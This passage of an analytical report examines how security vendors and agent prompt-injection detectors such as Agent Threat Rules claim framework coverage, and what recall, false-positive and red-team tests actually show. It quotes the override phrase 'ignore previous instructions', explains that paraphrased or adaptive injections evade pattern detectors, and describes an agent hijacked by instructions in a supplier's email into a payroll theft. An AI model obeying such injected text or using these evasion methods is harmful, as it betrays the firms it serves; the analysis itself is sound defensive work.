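Elastic and Splunk each had a rule that detected when somebody ran nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses, with certain options, as several attackers have done. The rules differed only in that Splunk's included one extra option. Elastic labelled its rule Application Layer Protocol (T1071), under the tactic Command and Control, while Splunk chose Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048), under Exfiltration. An investigator using Elastic would suspect that somebody was controlling the computer remotely,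 and one using Splunk would suspect data theft. Both labels are defensible, since an attacker can hide either orders or stolen data in address look-ups.

In another case, a single command would set off a rule in Carbon Black, Elastic and Splunk. The rules look for a trick that attackers use with Meterpreter, a hacking tool, to take over another user's permissions. Carbon Black and Elastic labelled their rules as access token manipulation (T1134). Splunk labelled its rule as using a command interpreter (T1059) and creating a system process (T1543). The same detection therefore adds one technique to the coverage of Carbon Black and Elastic, and two different techniques to Splunk's.

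Labels varied even within one product. Carbon Black had two rules for the NotPetya malware, and only the broader one was labelled as password theft (T1003), even though every event that triggered the narrower rule also triggered the broader one.

### Whether inconsistent labels do any harm

When Virkud and colleagues shared their results with MITRE, one staff member argued that inconsistent labels may not be a problem and could even be useful. MITRE's staff thought that people evaluating a product should look at exactly what it detected and not rely on coverage. An analyst who reads the nslookup alert can see the command itself and treats the label as a suggestion about what the attacker wanted. If two products label the command differently, the analyst might consider both possibilities.

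The researchers accept inconsistent labels when experienced professionals use ATT&CK to explain an alert, but they think using coverage as a score is harmful. A score is only meaningful if its unit is consistent, and here one vendor gets credit for T1071 and another for T1048 for practically the same rule. A buyer who compares their coverage charts will see that each vendor covers a technique the other lacks, but this doesn't reflect a real difference between the rules.

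There is some evidence that buyers read the charts this way, though it is one company's impression of its customers rather than a survey. Staff at the company, which assesses cyber risk, told the researchers that customers often chose products based on advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". In its guidance, MITRE warns against treating ATT&CK as a bingo card and against assuming that one way of detecting a technique is enough. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) reports vendor data in which defences blocked one password-stealing tool 94%, 17% or 3% of the time, depending on where it looked for the passwords.

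Virkud and colleagues didn't run any attacks, so they can't say whether products with higher coverage catch more of them. They might, because a vendor that writes many rules may also write better ones, but three products with coverage between 48% and 55% are too few and too similar to test this. The researchers also had to use products whose rules they could read, and most leading vendors keep theirs secret. They did establish that coverage can halve when weak rules are removed, and that it depends on arbitrary choices between labels. Either problem is enough to make a difference of a few percentage points between two products meaningless.

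### What MITRE's product evaluations measure

MITRE also tests security products. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, which began in 2018, MITRE's staff imitate the methods of a known group of attackers, step by step, on computers that the product is protecting. They record how the product responds to each substep.

*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the detection categories MITRE used in its rounds up to 2022. "None" means the product has no data about the substep. "Telemetry" means it recorded the event but didn't judge it malicious, so nobody would have received an alert. In the three higher categories, the product recognised malicious behaviour. In the first of these it identified nothing further, in the second it also identified the attacker's goal (the tactic), and in the third it identified both the goal and the method (the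 technique).

Vendors can turn these records into very different percentages. CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across the 20 steps of a round that imitated the groups Carbanak and FIN7. According to Shen, Li and colleagues, the product missed 22 of the 174 substeps in those steps and detected another 88 without raising an alarm, leaving 64 (37%) with an alarm. CrowdStrike's figure would make sense if detecting any substep counted as detecting the whole step. Technique coverage has the same weakness, since one rule counts as covering every procedure under a technique.

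MITRE itself publishes no scores or rankings. *EDR und XDR*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, calls the evaluation an open-book test because MITRE names the attackers months in advance and vendors prepare their products for them. Vendors can also change settings during the test, and MITRE marks any detection that appears only after such a change. These detections show that a vendor can configure its product to catch a known attack, but most customers will face attacks that were not announced in advance.

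Until 2024, a vendor could also do well by raising an alert about nearly everything. In that year's round, MITRE added harmless activity and recorded false positives and the number of alerts, according to Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates, CyberScoop reported in *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*.

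The latest round of ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations with published results is from December 2025. MITRE (2025) tested products against attacks on cloud systems for the first time. The two scenarios imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a group that works for the Chinese state. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reports that MITRE put more weight on blocking attacks and on alerts that give security teams useful context. Only eleven companies took part. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew, which SC Media attributes to the resources required.

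Several of the eleven vendors advertised perfect results. CrowdStrike (2025) claimed 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives. Including false positives is more informative than giving a detection rate alone, and not every vendor could claim to have none. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos all blocked harmless activity in one test.

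MITRE dropped another test, in which an attacker changed which outside systems a company trusts to confirm its users' identities, because the attack was too difficult to distinguish from an administrator's legitimate work. The payroll theft poses the same difficulty, since the agent used only permissions it already had. A perfect result in the 2025 round therefore does not cover the kind of attack that matters most to the bookkeeper's firm.

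A MITRE evaluation gives a buyer much better evidence than a coverage chart, because evaluators carried out the attacks and recorded what happened. But the results apply only to the procedures tested, in the order they were run, against a product whose vendor had time to prepare. Results from different years aren't comparable, since MITRE has repeatedly changed its categories and metrics.

The programme may also be losing its position as the common test. The security company Field Effect (2026) announced in May that it would take part in a 2026 round. But *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by September, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos had joined PIVOT, a new programme from the British testing company SE Labs.

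### How well trained annotators agree

The vendors' labels might disagree because the categories are hopelessly vague, or because each vendor applies them in its own way. Studies in which two people label the same material help to separate these explanations. Researchers usually report the result as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly call values between about 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial" agreement.

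For *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, coders assigned each attack to one of eight classes and agreed on 79% of them. The reported kappa of 0.75 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 14%, since (0.79 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14) ≈ 0.75. The coders agreed 99% of the time on whether a source had an empirical component, but kappa was about zero because nearly every source had one. If one coder answered yes for all 98 sources and the other for 97, they would agree on 97 of 98, as chance predicts, so their agreement would be no evidence that they could recognise a source without an empirical component.

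The kappa of 0.75 covers only attacks that both coders recorded and classified. Before comparing notes, they had 367 distinct attack records between them, and 159 of these met that condition. Most of the rest were attacks that one coder had missed, split or combined differently. Agreement was much lower on some other questions. For example, kappa was 0.37 for which part of a system a safeguard protects.

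OWASP's categories were applied about as consistently. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) had two people label 100 public security advisories using OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications. The labelers followed a detailed written guide and could give an advisory more than one label. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.76 by kappa and 0.95 by Gwet's AC1. AC1 is less sensitive to categories that are very common or very rare, and most of OWASP's ten risks probably don't apply to most advisories.

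In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (Das, Banik and colleagues, 2026), two cybersecurity researchers checked 147 existing ATT&CK mappings from 25 attack reports. They judged whether MITRE's definition of the technique supported each mapping fully, partly or not at all. They agreed on 132 mappings (90%). Weighted kappa, which treats "fully" against "not at all" as a worse disagreement than "fully" against "partly", was 0.67. This task is easier than labelling from scratch, because the raters only had to judge a technique that somebody else had chosen.

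In *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts working independently had the harder task of identifying the ATT&CK techniques in 150 reports, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.76.

These figures are compatible with the 12.5% agreement between products. That percentage is a raw share of labels, so it isn't on the same scale as kappa, but correcting it for chance wouldn't raise it. The annotators probably agreed more because each pair read the same text and followed common instructions or definitions. The vendors labelled different rules, some of which detected different behaviour, and usually relied on an individual analyst's judgement. The number of categories doesn't explain the gap. Shifat's annotators had only ten risks to choose from, but Cheng's experts found 125 different techniques and still agreed well.

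Therefore, vendors could probably make their labels more consistent by adopting a common guide and having a second person independently label a sample. A buyer could then compare two coverage charts with more confidence that T1048 means the same thing in both.

But agreement doesn't guarantee a label is right. After Das's raters discussed their disagreements, the researchers removed nine of the 147 handmade mappings and changed 25 others, together almost a quarter of the set.

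## What tests of agent detectors show beside their framework claims

Consistent labels would make coverage charts easier to compare, but they wouldn't show whether a detector catches attacks. The project behind Agent Threat Rules (ATR), a free set of detection rules for attacks on agents, publishes test results as well as framework claims. According to the June 2026 README for version 3.5.0, its 652 rules cover all ten of OWASP's agentic risks and 78 of the 85 techniques in SAFE-MCP, a catalogue of attacks on systems that use the Model Context Protocol. In the project's own tests, the same rules caught 97.2% of one set of attacks and none of another.

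### How an ATR rule gets its labels

ATR relies mainly on regular expressions, which are patterns that software compares with text character by character. A simplified rule in the README looks for the phrase "ignore previous instructions", with or without the word "all". The rule's author has labelled it LLM01:2025, ASI01 and AML.T0051, so a rule that matches this one phrase counts as coverage of prompt injection in three lists.

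The example comes with two tests. The rule must flag a message containing the phrase but not a request to ignore a typo. The project requires at least one test of each kind for an experimental rule and five for a stable one.

Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* quotes the project's maintainer, Adam Lin, as saying that every rule in the evaluations with the worst results had passed its own tests. This can happen because a rule's own tests check that it matches what its author had in mind, and attackers may write something else.

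### Coverage that was full from the start

ATR grew quickly during 2026, so its project pages show what happened to coverage and recall as the number of rules rose.

| Project page | Rules | OWASP agentic risks | SAFE-MCP techniques | Recall on a set of 850 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website, April 2026 | 100 | 10 of 10 | 78 of 85 | 61.2% |
| README in package 3.0.5, May 2026 | 421 to 450, depending on the passage | 10 of 10 | 78 of 85 | 63.2%, for version 3.0.0-alpha.1 |
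| README for version 3.5.0, June 2026 | 652 | 10 of 10 | 78 of 85 | 63.6% |

The Agent Threat Rules website already described all ten OWASP risks as "fully covered" when there were only 100 rules, so the OWASP figure couldn't rise. Recall on the 850 samples rose by 2.4 percentage points while the number of rules grew more than sixfold. The new rules may well catch attacks that aren't in this set, but a buyer couldn't have predicted recall on these samples from the rule count or the coverage figure.

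The SAFE-MCP figure is even older. According to Agent Threat Rules' *SAFE-MCP Gap Analysis* (2026), it comes from a mapping of version 0.4.0, dated 28 March. The analysis also explains why seven techniques are missing, which is more useful than the fraction itself. Three of them happen in the infrastructure beneath the agent, such as an escape from the container that runs a tool server, where ATR has nothing to read. ATR's method cannot detect another two, and the remaining two are outside its scope.

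The README also claims coverage of all four functions of NIST's AI RMF, but adds that NIST doesn't endorse the mapping. Those functions are work that an organisation does, so a text pattern can't carry them out.

Another detector, Sunglasses, has more patterns than ATR but claims less coverage. Sunglasses' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* lists 856 patterns and counts six of the ten risks as covered and one as partly covered. It lists the other three, ASI07 (communication between agents), ASI08 (cascading failures) and ASI10 (rogue agents), as gaps. A buyer ranking the two products by coverage would put ATR first, but the difference may come entirely from what each project counts as covered.

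Agent Threat Rules' *Research*, a page on the project's website in April, gives some reason to prefer the stricter reading. It acknowledges that ATR evaluates each event separately and can't connect a series of messages that look harmless one by one. Cascading failures spread from one agent to the next. A rule might catch one message in such a chain, which could justify a label but hardly the description "fully covered".

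### Claims that state their limits

For each risk, *Security Framework Coverage* by Lakera, an AI security company, lists in separate columns what Lakera's product does while an agent runs, what it checks in the agent's setup, and what the customer has to build. For ASI07, it states that the product helps only indirectly, by inspecting the messages agents exchange if the customer sends them through Lakera's API. The customer still has to check which agent sent a message.

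The bookkeeper's firm could use this table to plan its remaining work, but not to estimate recall, because the page gives no test results. The page also still uses OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications.

Microsoft, which has added ATR rules to its Agent Governance Toolkit, also acknowledges the toolkit's limits. Microsoft's mapping lists detection for nine of OWASP's ten LLM risks, but for six risks the detection modules aren't connected to the part of the toolkit that enforces policy, so a module could recognise an attack without stopping the agent. Microsoft rates its coverage of prompt injection as "Partial" because the toolkit looks for patterns and doesn't analyse meaning.

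King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest definition of coverage in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. To study evidence for detecting attacks, they recorded 4,047 agent sessions, some with attacks and some without. For each session they kept the agent's messages, its tool calls, and its programs' requests to open files, contact other computers or do other things that go through the kernel, the core of the operating system.

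King and colleagues compared their attacks with 25 OWASP categories, made up of the ten risks on the 2025 LLM list and the fifteen threats T1 to T15. They count 11 as represented and three as partly covered, and explain why each of the others is missing. They count a category as represented if at least one attack falls under it, which they call "a claim about presence rather than exhaustive coverage". Their abstract gives only the combined figure of 14, including the three partly covered categories.

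This definition describes coverage by a collection of attacks, but it transfers easily to detectors. Under it, ATR's "10 of 10" means that each risk has at least one rule.

The study also shows how much detection can vary within one category. King and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless session. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. They averaged the results of ten detectors for two kinds of attack that both count as Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02).

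| Attack | Using messages and tool calls | Using kernel records |
|---|---|---|
| A tool reads passwords directly | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| A tool quietly copies data into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 |

In the second attack, neither the reading nor the copying appears in the agent's transcript. A product that inspects only transcripts could therefore carry the LLM02 label and detect the first attack well but be nearly useless against the second.

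### Recall from 0% to 99%

The project ran ATR's tests itself, mostly on attacks that others had collected. The Agent Threat Rules README reports all of these results for version 3.5.0 on 16 June 2026.

| Test set | Samples | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-team attempts (hh-rlhf) | 4,957 | 99.1% |
| garak, jailbreaks collected in the wild | 650 | 97.2% |
| HackAPrompt | 4,780 | 69.6% |
| PINT-format set | 850, including harmless ones | 63.6% |
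| garak, all attack families | 3,475 | 38.3% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 2.8% |
| PromptBench | 3,280 | 0.0% |
| PromptInject | 1,080 | 0.0% |

Two of these rows come from garak, NVIDIA's tool for testing LLMs. The short description of package 3.0.5 of Agent Threat Rules gave "97.1% recall on NVIDIA garak", a figure for the narrow set of jailbreaks. The README in the same package gave 38.5% for the full set. The project publishes both figures and explains the difference, but someone who reads only the description will see only the higher one. Even the 97% is weak evidence about the attack on the bookkeeper's agent, because jailbreaks mostly come from the user and that agent followed instructions in a supplier's email.

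The project attributes the zeros to paraphrase. Its patterns catch "ignore previous instructions" but not "please set aside the guidance you were given earlier", and it says regular expressions by their nature cannot catch such rewording. In April it also listed non-English attacks as undetectable, though later versions have rules for some Chinese, Japanese and Korean attacks.

ATR's failure on HarmBench is less serious. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb, and the project reasonably points out that these aren't prompt injections. But that makes the 99.1% in the first row puzzling, because Anthropic's red-team attempts also include many plain requests for harmful help. Perhaps a rule is matching the format of those transcripts rather than what people asked. Running ATR on harmless conversations in the same format would show whether it is.

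ATR's README also lists 100% precision and a 0.0% false-positive rate for most of these sets, including PromptBench. Precision is the share of alerts that are genuine, so it is undefined on PromptBench, where the rules raised no alerts. The false-positive rate is undefined for any set made up only of attacks, because the set has no harmless inputs to flag by mistake. The README notes that the project records an undefined false-positive rate as zero, but a reader who sees only the table could mistake that zero for a measured result.

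The PINT-format set does contain harmless samples. Its results are consistent with 450 attacks and 400 harmless samples, with 286 attacks caught and one false alarm. In May the project reported a false-positive rate of 0.0%, which couldn't be right given a precision of 99.7%, and in June it changed the rate to 0.25%. Earlier pages called the set PINT, which is the name of an outside benchmark, but the project has since renamed it to say that it is public data in PINT's format. A buyer comparing ATR with a product tested on the real PINT would have been comparing results from different tests.

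ATR also scores 100% on two test sets named after frameworks, with 182 samples based on MITRE ATLAS and 56 based on OWASP's LLM list. ATLAS describes techniques and isn't a collection of attack messages, so "100% recall on MITRE ATLAS" does not establish that the rules detect every technique in the catalogue. A buyer would need to see how the project turned the catalogue into samples, and whether the rules' authors had read those samples before writing the rules.

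### What a false-positive rate costs

Since version 3.5.0, ATR's users can choose which rules to run. The default "hunt" mode runs nearly all of them and flags about 9% of the harmless samples in a collection of 65,000. The "enforce" mode, meant for automatic blocking, runs only the most mature rules and adds an extra check, which lowers the rate to about 0.24%. The project warns that this mode catches fewer attacks. The test results above are for hunt mode, so the 97.2% recall does not apply to the mode with the 0.24% false-positive rate.

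Readers of a funding appeal for ATR on Manifund could be tempted to make a similar combination, because the appeal lists 97.1% recall on garak directly above a 0.20% false-positive rate on harmless "skills", the add-ons that agents download. The two figures come from different kinds of text, and a detector that raises few false alarms on one kind can raise many on the other.

How much this matters depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a company's agents process 100,000 events, ten of which are attacks. A detector with a recall of 60%, close to ATR's result on the PINT-format set, would flag six of the attacks. Its false-positive rate determines how many harmless events someone has to read to find those six.

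| False-positive rate | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | About 9,000 | 6 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 1% | About 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 168 |
| 0.24% | About 240 | 6 | 1 in 41 |
| 0.1% | About 100 | 6 | 1 in 18 |

If the events all occur in one day and each alert takes a minute to check, a 1% rate means nearly 17 hours of checking a day. The third row probably makes ATR's enforce mode look better than it is, since the mode's recall may be well below 60%.

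For half the alerts to be genuine, false alerts would have to be as rare as true ones. With a recall r, a attacks and n events in total, the false-positive rate f would have to be

f = ra / (n − a) = (0.6 × 10) / 99,990 ≈ 0.006%

Small tests can't establish a rate that low. If a detector raises no false alarms on 400 harmless samples, its true false-alarm rate could still be 0.7%, since a detector with that rate would raise none in about 6% of such tests. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.006%, a tester would need about 50,000 harmless samples without one false alarm. The samples would also have to resemble what the customer's agents read.

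### False alarms on an agent's own data

That last condition appears difficult to meet. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (October 2026) compares prompt injection detectors and measures how often they flag harmless tool outputs, meaning the text an agent gets back when it searches files or looks up a booking. The rates range from 0% to over 90%.

The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails. It flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks, and 66.9% of those from another benchmark, τ-bench. The flagged outputs contained no instructions, and a typical one was a password confirmation. A customer who tested the detector only on a sample of emails would not have seen how often it flags harmless tool outputs.

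False alarms affect a larger share of tasks than of outputs. If every alert stopped the agent, ProtectAI v2 would have halted 69.1% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks. Another detector, Wolf Defender, flagged 0.9% of outputs and would have halted 3.1% of tasks, while one from Horizon-Labs would have halted none. The low rates for these last two don't show that they catch attacks, since a detector that never raised an alert would also score 0%.

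Detectors that were noisy on AgentDojo tended to be noisy on τ-bench too. Testing a detector on one realistic set of agent data therefore gives some idea of how it will behave on another, which the tests on ordinary text did not do.

Recall also changes with the type of attack. *ToolSafe* (2026), which proposes its own detector and so benefits from showing weaknesses in others, tests models that judge whether an agent's tool call is harmful. GPT-4o recognised 96% of the harmful calls when the user had asked for something malicious, but 60% on another set where the harmful calls resulted from prompt injection. Several models also flagged harmless calls merely because the conversation already contained an injection. An operator might welcome an alert then, but blocking the call stops legitimate work.

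### Two existing tools on recorded attacks

King and colleagues tested two security tools that they hadn't built. One was Cisco's mcp-scanner, which reads the descriptions of an agent's tools before the agent runs. It searches for fixed patterns, as does the Cisco scanner that includes ATR rules, which is a separate product. The researchers ran version 4.8.1, without its optional LLM, on sessions in which the agent could use tools from an outside server.

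The scanner flagged 116 of 731 successful attacks, a recall of 15.9%, and 16.3% of the other sessions, so it was no more likely to flag a session with a successful attack than one without. Some malicious descriptions used wording that its patterns didn't include. More importantly, 52 of the 82 tampered tools had altered code but an unchanged description, which gave the scanner nothing to detect.

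The 16.3% figure is somewhat unfair to Cisco because King and colleagues counted a session as an attack only if the attack took effect. In some of the other sessions, the agent had a tampered tool but never used it. The test would have counted a correct warning about that tool as a false positive. This problem doesn't affect the recall figure.

The second tool was Falco, which monitors system events on Linux. With the default rules that the researchers could apply to their data, it raised at least one alert in every session, so its recall and false-positive rate were both 100%. Those rules flag programs that open a command shell or write hidden temporary files, and the coding agent in the study did both in its normal work. Sophos has also seen harmless coding agents trigger its endpoint rules. A vendor could truthfully advertise Falco's 100% recall in this test, even though the presence of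 an alert did not help distinguish malicious sessions from harmless ones.

King and colleagues' own detectors did much better on the same sessions. The three that they had trained or supplied with their data caught 92% to 98% of attacks, with false-positive rates of 2.6% to 4.0%. But unlike Cisco's, those detectors had already been given other examples of the same kinds of attack. The researchers, five of whom work for Amazon Web Services, also argue in the paper for the kind of evidence their detectors use.

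They also ran a harder test, leaving out whole families of attacks during training. Their best model still reached an AUROC of 0.92. When they hid most of the internet addresses and the names of temporary files and retrained the model, its AUROC fell to 0.76. The model evidently relied partly on such details, which may differ in real attacks. Hiding them also removes legitimate clues about where data is going, so the lower score may be too pessimistic.

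### When the attacks are new

A fixed test set contains only attacks that somebody has already written. The best-known demonstration of this limit is CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which NIST published in January 2025. It tested an agent's resistance to indirect prompt injection without a separate detector. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the attacks then in AgentDojo unusually well.

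CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of AgentDojo's simulated office tasks and tested them on held-out ones. The strongest existing attack had hijacked the agent 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, messaging and banking environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system.

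The model is now two years old, so the 81% isn't an estimate for current agents. It also doesn't measure how far any detector's recall would fall. But the agent was the same in both results, and a buyer who had seen only the first would have thought it fairly safe. Detectors, too, generally do much worse against attackers who adapt to them than against published attacks.

Developers can also raise a detector's score on a public test set without improving its detection of other attacks. Between May and June, ATR's recall on 44 examples from the testing tool promptfoo rose from 79.5% (35 caught) to 97.7% (43 caught). Over the same period, its recall on the full garak set went from 38.5% to 38.3%. ATR's developers may have written rules for the promptfoo examples it had missed. That's a sensible way to maintain a rule set, but those examples no longer show how the rules perform on attacks the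 developers haven't seen.

CAISI also found that testing an attack only once understates the risk. Across five malicious tasks, the average attack success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

Repeated attempts make it more likely both that an attack gets past a detector and that the detector flags at least one attempt. Suppose an attacker sends the bookkeeper's agent five differently worded emails, and a detector has a 60% chance of flagging each one, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one gets past it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, and the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. If the firm only blocks the flagged emails, the attacker will probably get one through. If somebody reads the first alert and stops the agent from processing more mail from that sender, the same detector may be good enough, provided it catches the first email and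 the alert isn't lost among a thousand false ones.

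## What evidence a mapping needs to count as assurance

Test results like those for ATR help a buyer only if the buyer knows which claim they support and why they should hold outside the test. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power set this out in an assurance case, which has three parts. The claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. The evidence is what somebody has observed, and the argument explains why the evidence makes the claim likely to be true. Vendors often leave out the argument, even though it contains the assumptions a buyer most needs to check.

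### Two versions of one claim

Suppose a vendor tells the bookkeeper's firm that its detector "covers ASI01", OWASP's entry for Agent Goal Hijack. As evidence, the vendor offers a rule for detecting hidden text and a table that links the rule to ASI01, because hidden text can hijack an agent. This may all be correct, but the claim would still be true if the rule missed every attack on the firm next year.

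A testable version needs much more detail.

| Part of the claim | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Agent | The firm's bookkeeping agent, with its current model and its tools for reading mail, searching files and sending mail |
| Data observed | The text and underlying code of incoming emails, and the agent's proposed tool calls |
| Procedures tested | White text, Base64, instructions in an attachment, instructions on a linked page, delayed instructions, and polite requests in ordinary business language |
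| Recall | At least 80%, counting only alerts that come before the agent acts |
| False-positive rate | Below 0.1% of harmless incoming emails |
| Version | Detector version 2.3, at its default threshold |
| Tester | An independent laboratory that wrote its attacks after the vendor had finished version 2.3 |

In this invented case, the laboratory sends 100 malicious emails for each procedure, and the detector flags 510 of the 600, or 85%. It also flags 10 of 20,000 harmless emails, or 0.05%. If the true false-positive rate were 0.1%, a result this low would occur only about 1% of the time. Recall as high as 85% would also be unlikely if true recall were below 80%. Both calculations assume that the emails are independent. If the laboratory produced each set of 100 by rewording one template, the test is much weaker than it looks.

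The average can also hide a weakness. Suppose the detector caught 94 of 100 emails for each of five procedures but only 40 of 100 polite requests. The total would still be 510 out of 600. An attacker who discovers this will send only polite requests, and recall against that attacker will be about 40%. The vendor should therefore state recall for each procedure.

The argument applies laboratory results to the firm, so it assumes that the firm runs the tested version at the tested threshold, that its ordinary mail resembles the harmless sample, and that attackers will use procedures like the six in the test. If the developer gives the agent access to a calendar, attackers can put instructions in invitations, which this detector doesn't read. The firm should then stop relying on the claim until somebody tests the new setup. The label "ASI01" would still be accurate, so a customer who looked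 only at labels wouldn't know about the change.

### The case for mapping to several frameworks

The best reason to map a detector to several frameworks is that different people have to use different ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, expects US courts to look to NIST's AI RMF rather than ISO/IEC 42001 when they judge whether a company took reasonable care. It argues that US courts and plaintiffs prefer free, public frameworks, especially those from a US government body. The bookkeeper's firm might also have a European customer who asks about ISO/IEC 42001 and a developer who works from OWASP's lists. Mappings let all of them discuss the same detector without learning each other's frameworks.

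Some of the more specific benefits that supporters claim, such as a shared vocabulary, need no performance data to support them. NetSPI, a security testing company, credits ATT&CK with giving defenders a common lexicon, though its article otherwise criticises how vendors use the framework. If the firm's developer and the vendor both write AML.T0051.001, each knows what kind of attack the other means. They need to use the same version and apply the labels consistently, which commercial vendors often fail to do with ATT&CK.

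Mappings also help buyers find gaps, but an empty entry is more informative than a filled one. If a vendor has mapped nothing to ASI07, the buyer learns that the vendor doesn't claim to detect forged messages between agents. The buyer can then restrict messages between agents or look for another product. A filled entry may represent a single weak rule, so the buyer needs test results before treating the threat as covered.

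A firm can use labels to route alerts to the right people. An alert labelled AML.T0086 could go to whoever handles data leaks, and one labelled ASI06 to the developer who can clear the agent's memory. Recall doesn't matter for this use, because only alerts the detector has raised can be routed. But the label has to be right for each alert, and one event can have several correct labels. In NetSPI's example, a single command that changes a Windows setting falls under two ATT&CK techniques and three tactics. A firm that routes alerts by tactic might send that one to three teams, each of which assumes another is dealing with it. The firm should test automatic routing on a sample of past alerts before relying on it.

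Mappings can also spare audited firms repeated work. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, says that clients can pursue ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, at the same time and save effort where the controls overlap, particularly in governance and data security. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Industry Leadership* also presents links between assurance frameworks as a way to reduce complexity. Both organisations have an interest in more certification, and neither gives a figure for the saving. The claim is still plausible, because if two standards require a firm to review who has access to its files, the firm can do one review and show both auditors the record. This requires a mapping that distinguishes equivalent requirements from those that only overlap. Reusing the record of a superficial review doesn't make it better evidence.

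### What outside checks establish

A buyer may be offered four kinds of outside check, and a good result from one can't replace the others.

| Check | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test of a detector | Recall and false-positive rate for the version, procedures and data tested | New procedures, and the customer's own data |
| Red-team exercise on a deployed agent | These testers, with this much time and access, rarely or never reached their goal | Which defence stopped them, and what better attackers could do |
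| Product certification | The product met published criteria, within a stated scope, when somebody checked | Anything outside the scope or the criteria |
| Audit of an organisation | The organisation follows its management process | Whether a particular detector catches attacks |

Laboratory tests are the best way to compare detectors because they can repeat the same attacks on each one and count the results, but they are a poor way to learn how well a detector works on a real company's mail. Realistic tests are scarce. Across 120 studies, Zhou and colleagues found that researchers evaluate defences on production services less than half as often as they evaluate attacks.

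In a red-team exercise, testers attack the agent as the customer runs it. A single success proves that the attack is possible, but the success rate is harder to interpret. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn that an attack success rate applies only to one session and may not be reproducible, and they suggest averaging over repeated runs. They also want attacks to suit the application's subject, such as banking questions for a banking chatbot. Comparing success rates across different kinds of applications can be misleading.

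A low success rate may also have little to do with the detector. Suppose testers send the bookkeeper's agent 40 malicious emails and two succeed, a success rate of 5%. If the detector flagged ten of the emails and the model didn't act on 28 others, the detector's recall was 25%. The firm could lose most of its protection by switching to a cheaper model, even with the same detector. The testers' report should therefore record which attempts raised an alert as well as which succeeded.

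*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI, contrasts an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which assesses the organisation, with a separate engagement that examines the conduct of one system. An assurance firm could carry out that engagement under ISAE 3000 (Revised), an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits, and check whether the system kept to its mandate. For the bookkeeper's agent, the firm might check whether the agent ever sent a file to an address outside an approved list. That check could uncover the payroll theft even if no detector had flagged it, provided the logs were complete.

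Several authors think buyers need checks on both the organisation and the product. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) treats ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI RMF and the EU's rules for high-risk AI as a usable baseline for new certification schemes. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes joint schemes that issue one certificate for an organisation's management system and another for its product. "Assured" currently has no fixed meaning. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which draws on pilot tests and expert interviews, concludes that current standards are inconsistent and largely private. The paper proposes its own framework, so its authors had some incentive to find fault with existing ones.

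### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is an attempt to certify the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls, covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an outside auditor collects evidence and reports on it, according to Schellman (2026), the first such auditor. The tests include thousands of adversarial scenarios. AIUC repeats them every quarter, and the auditor returns once a year. Sensiba, which became an accredited auditor in November, says its role is to review production code, configuration and logs.

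Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes an assessment process that usually takes four to eight weeks. The company and its assessors first agree which agents to include, then AIUC looks for gaps and helps the company fix them. AIUC next tests the agent for problems such as prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls, and the auditor makes the final assessment.

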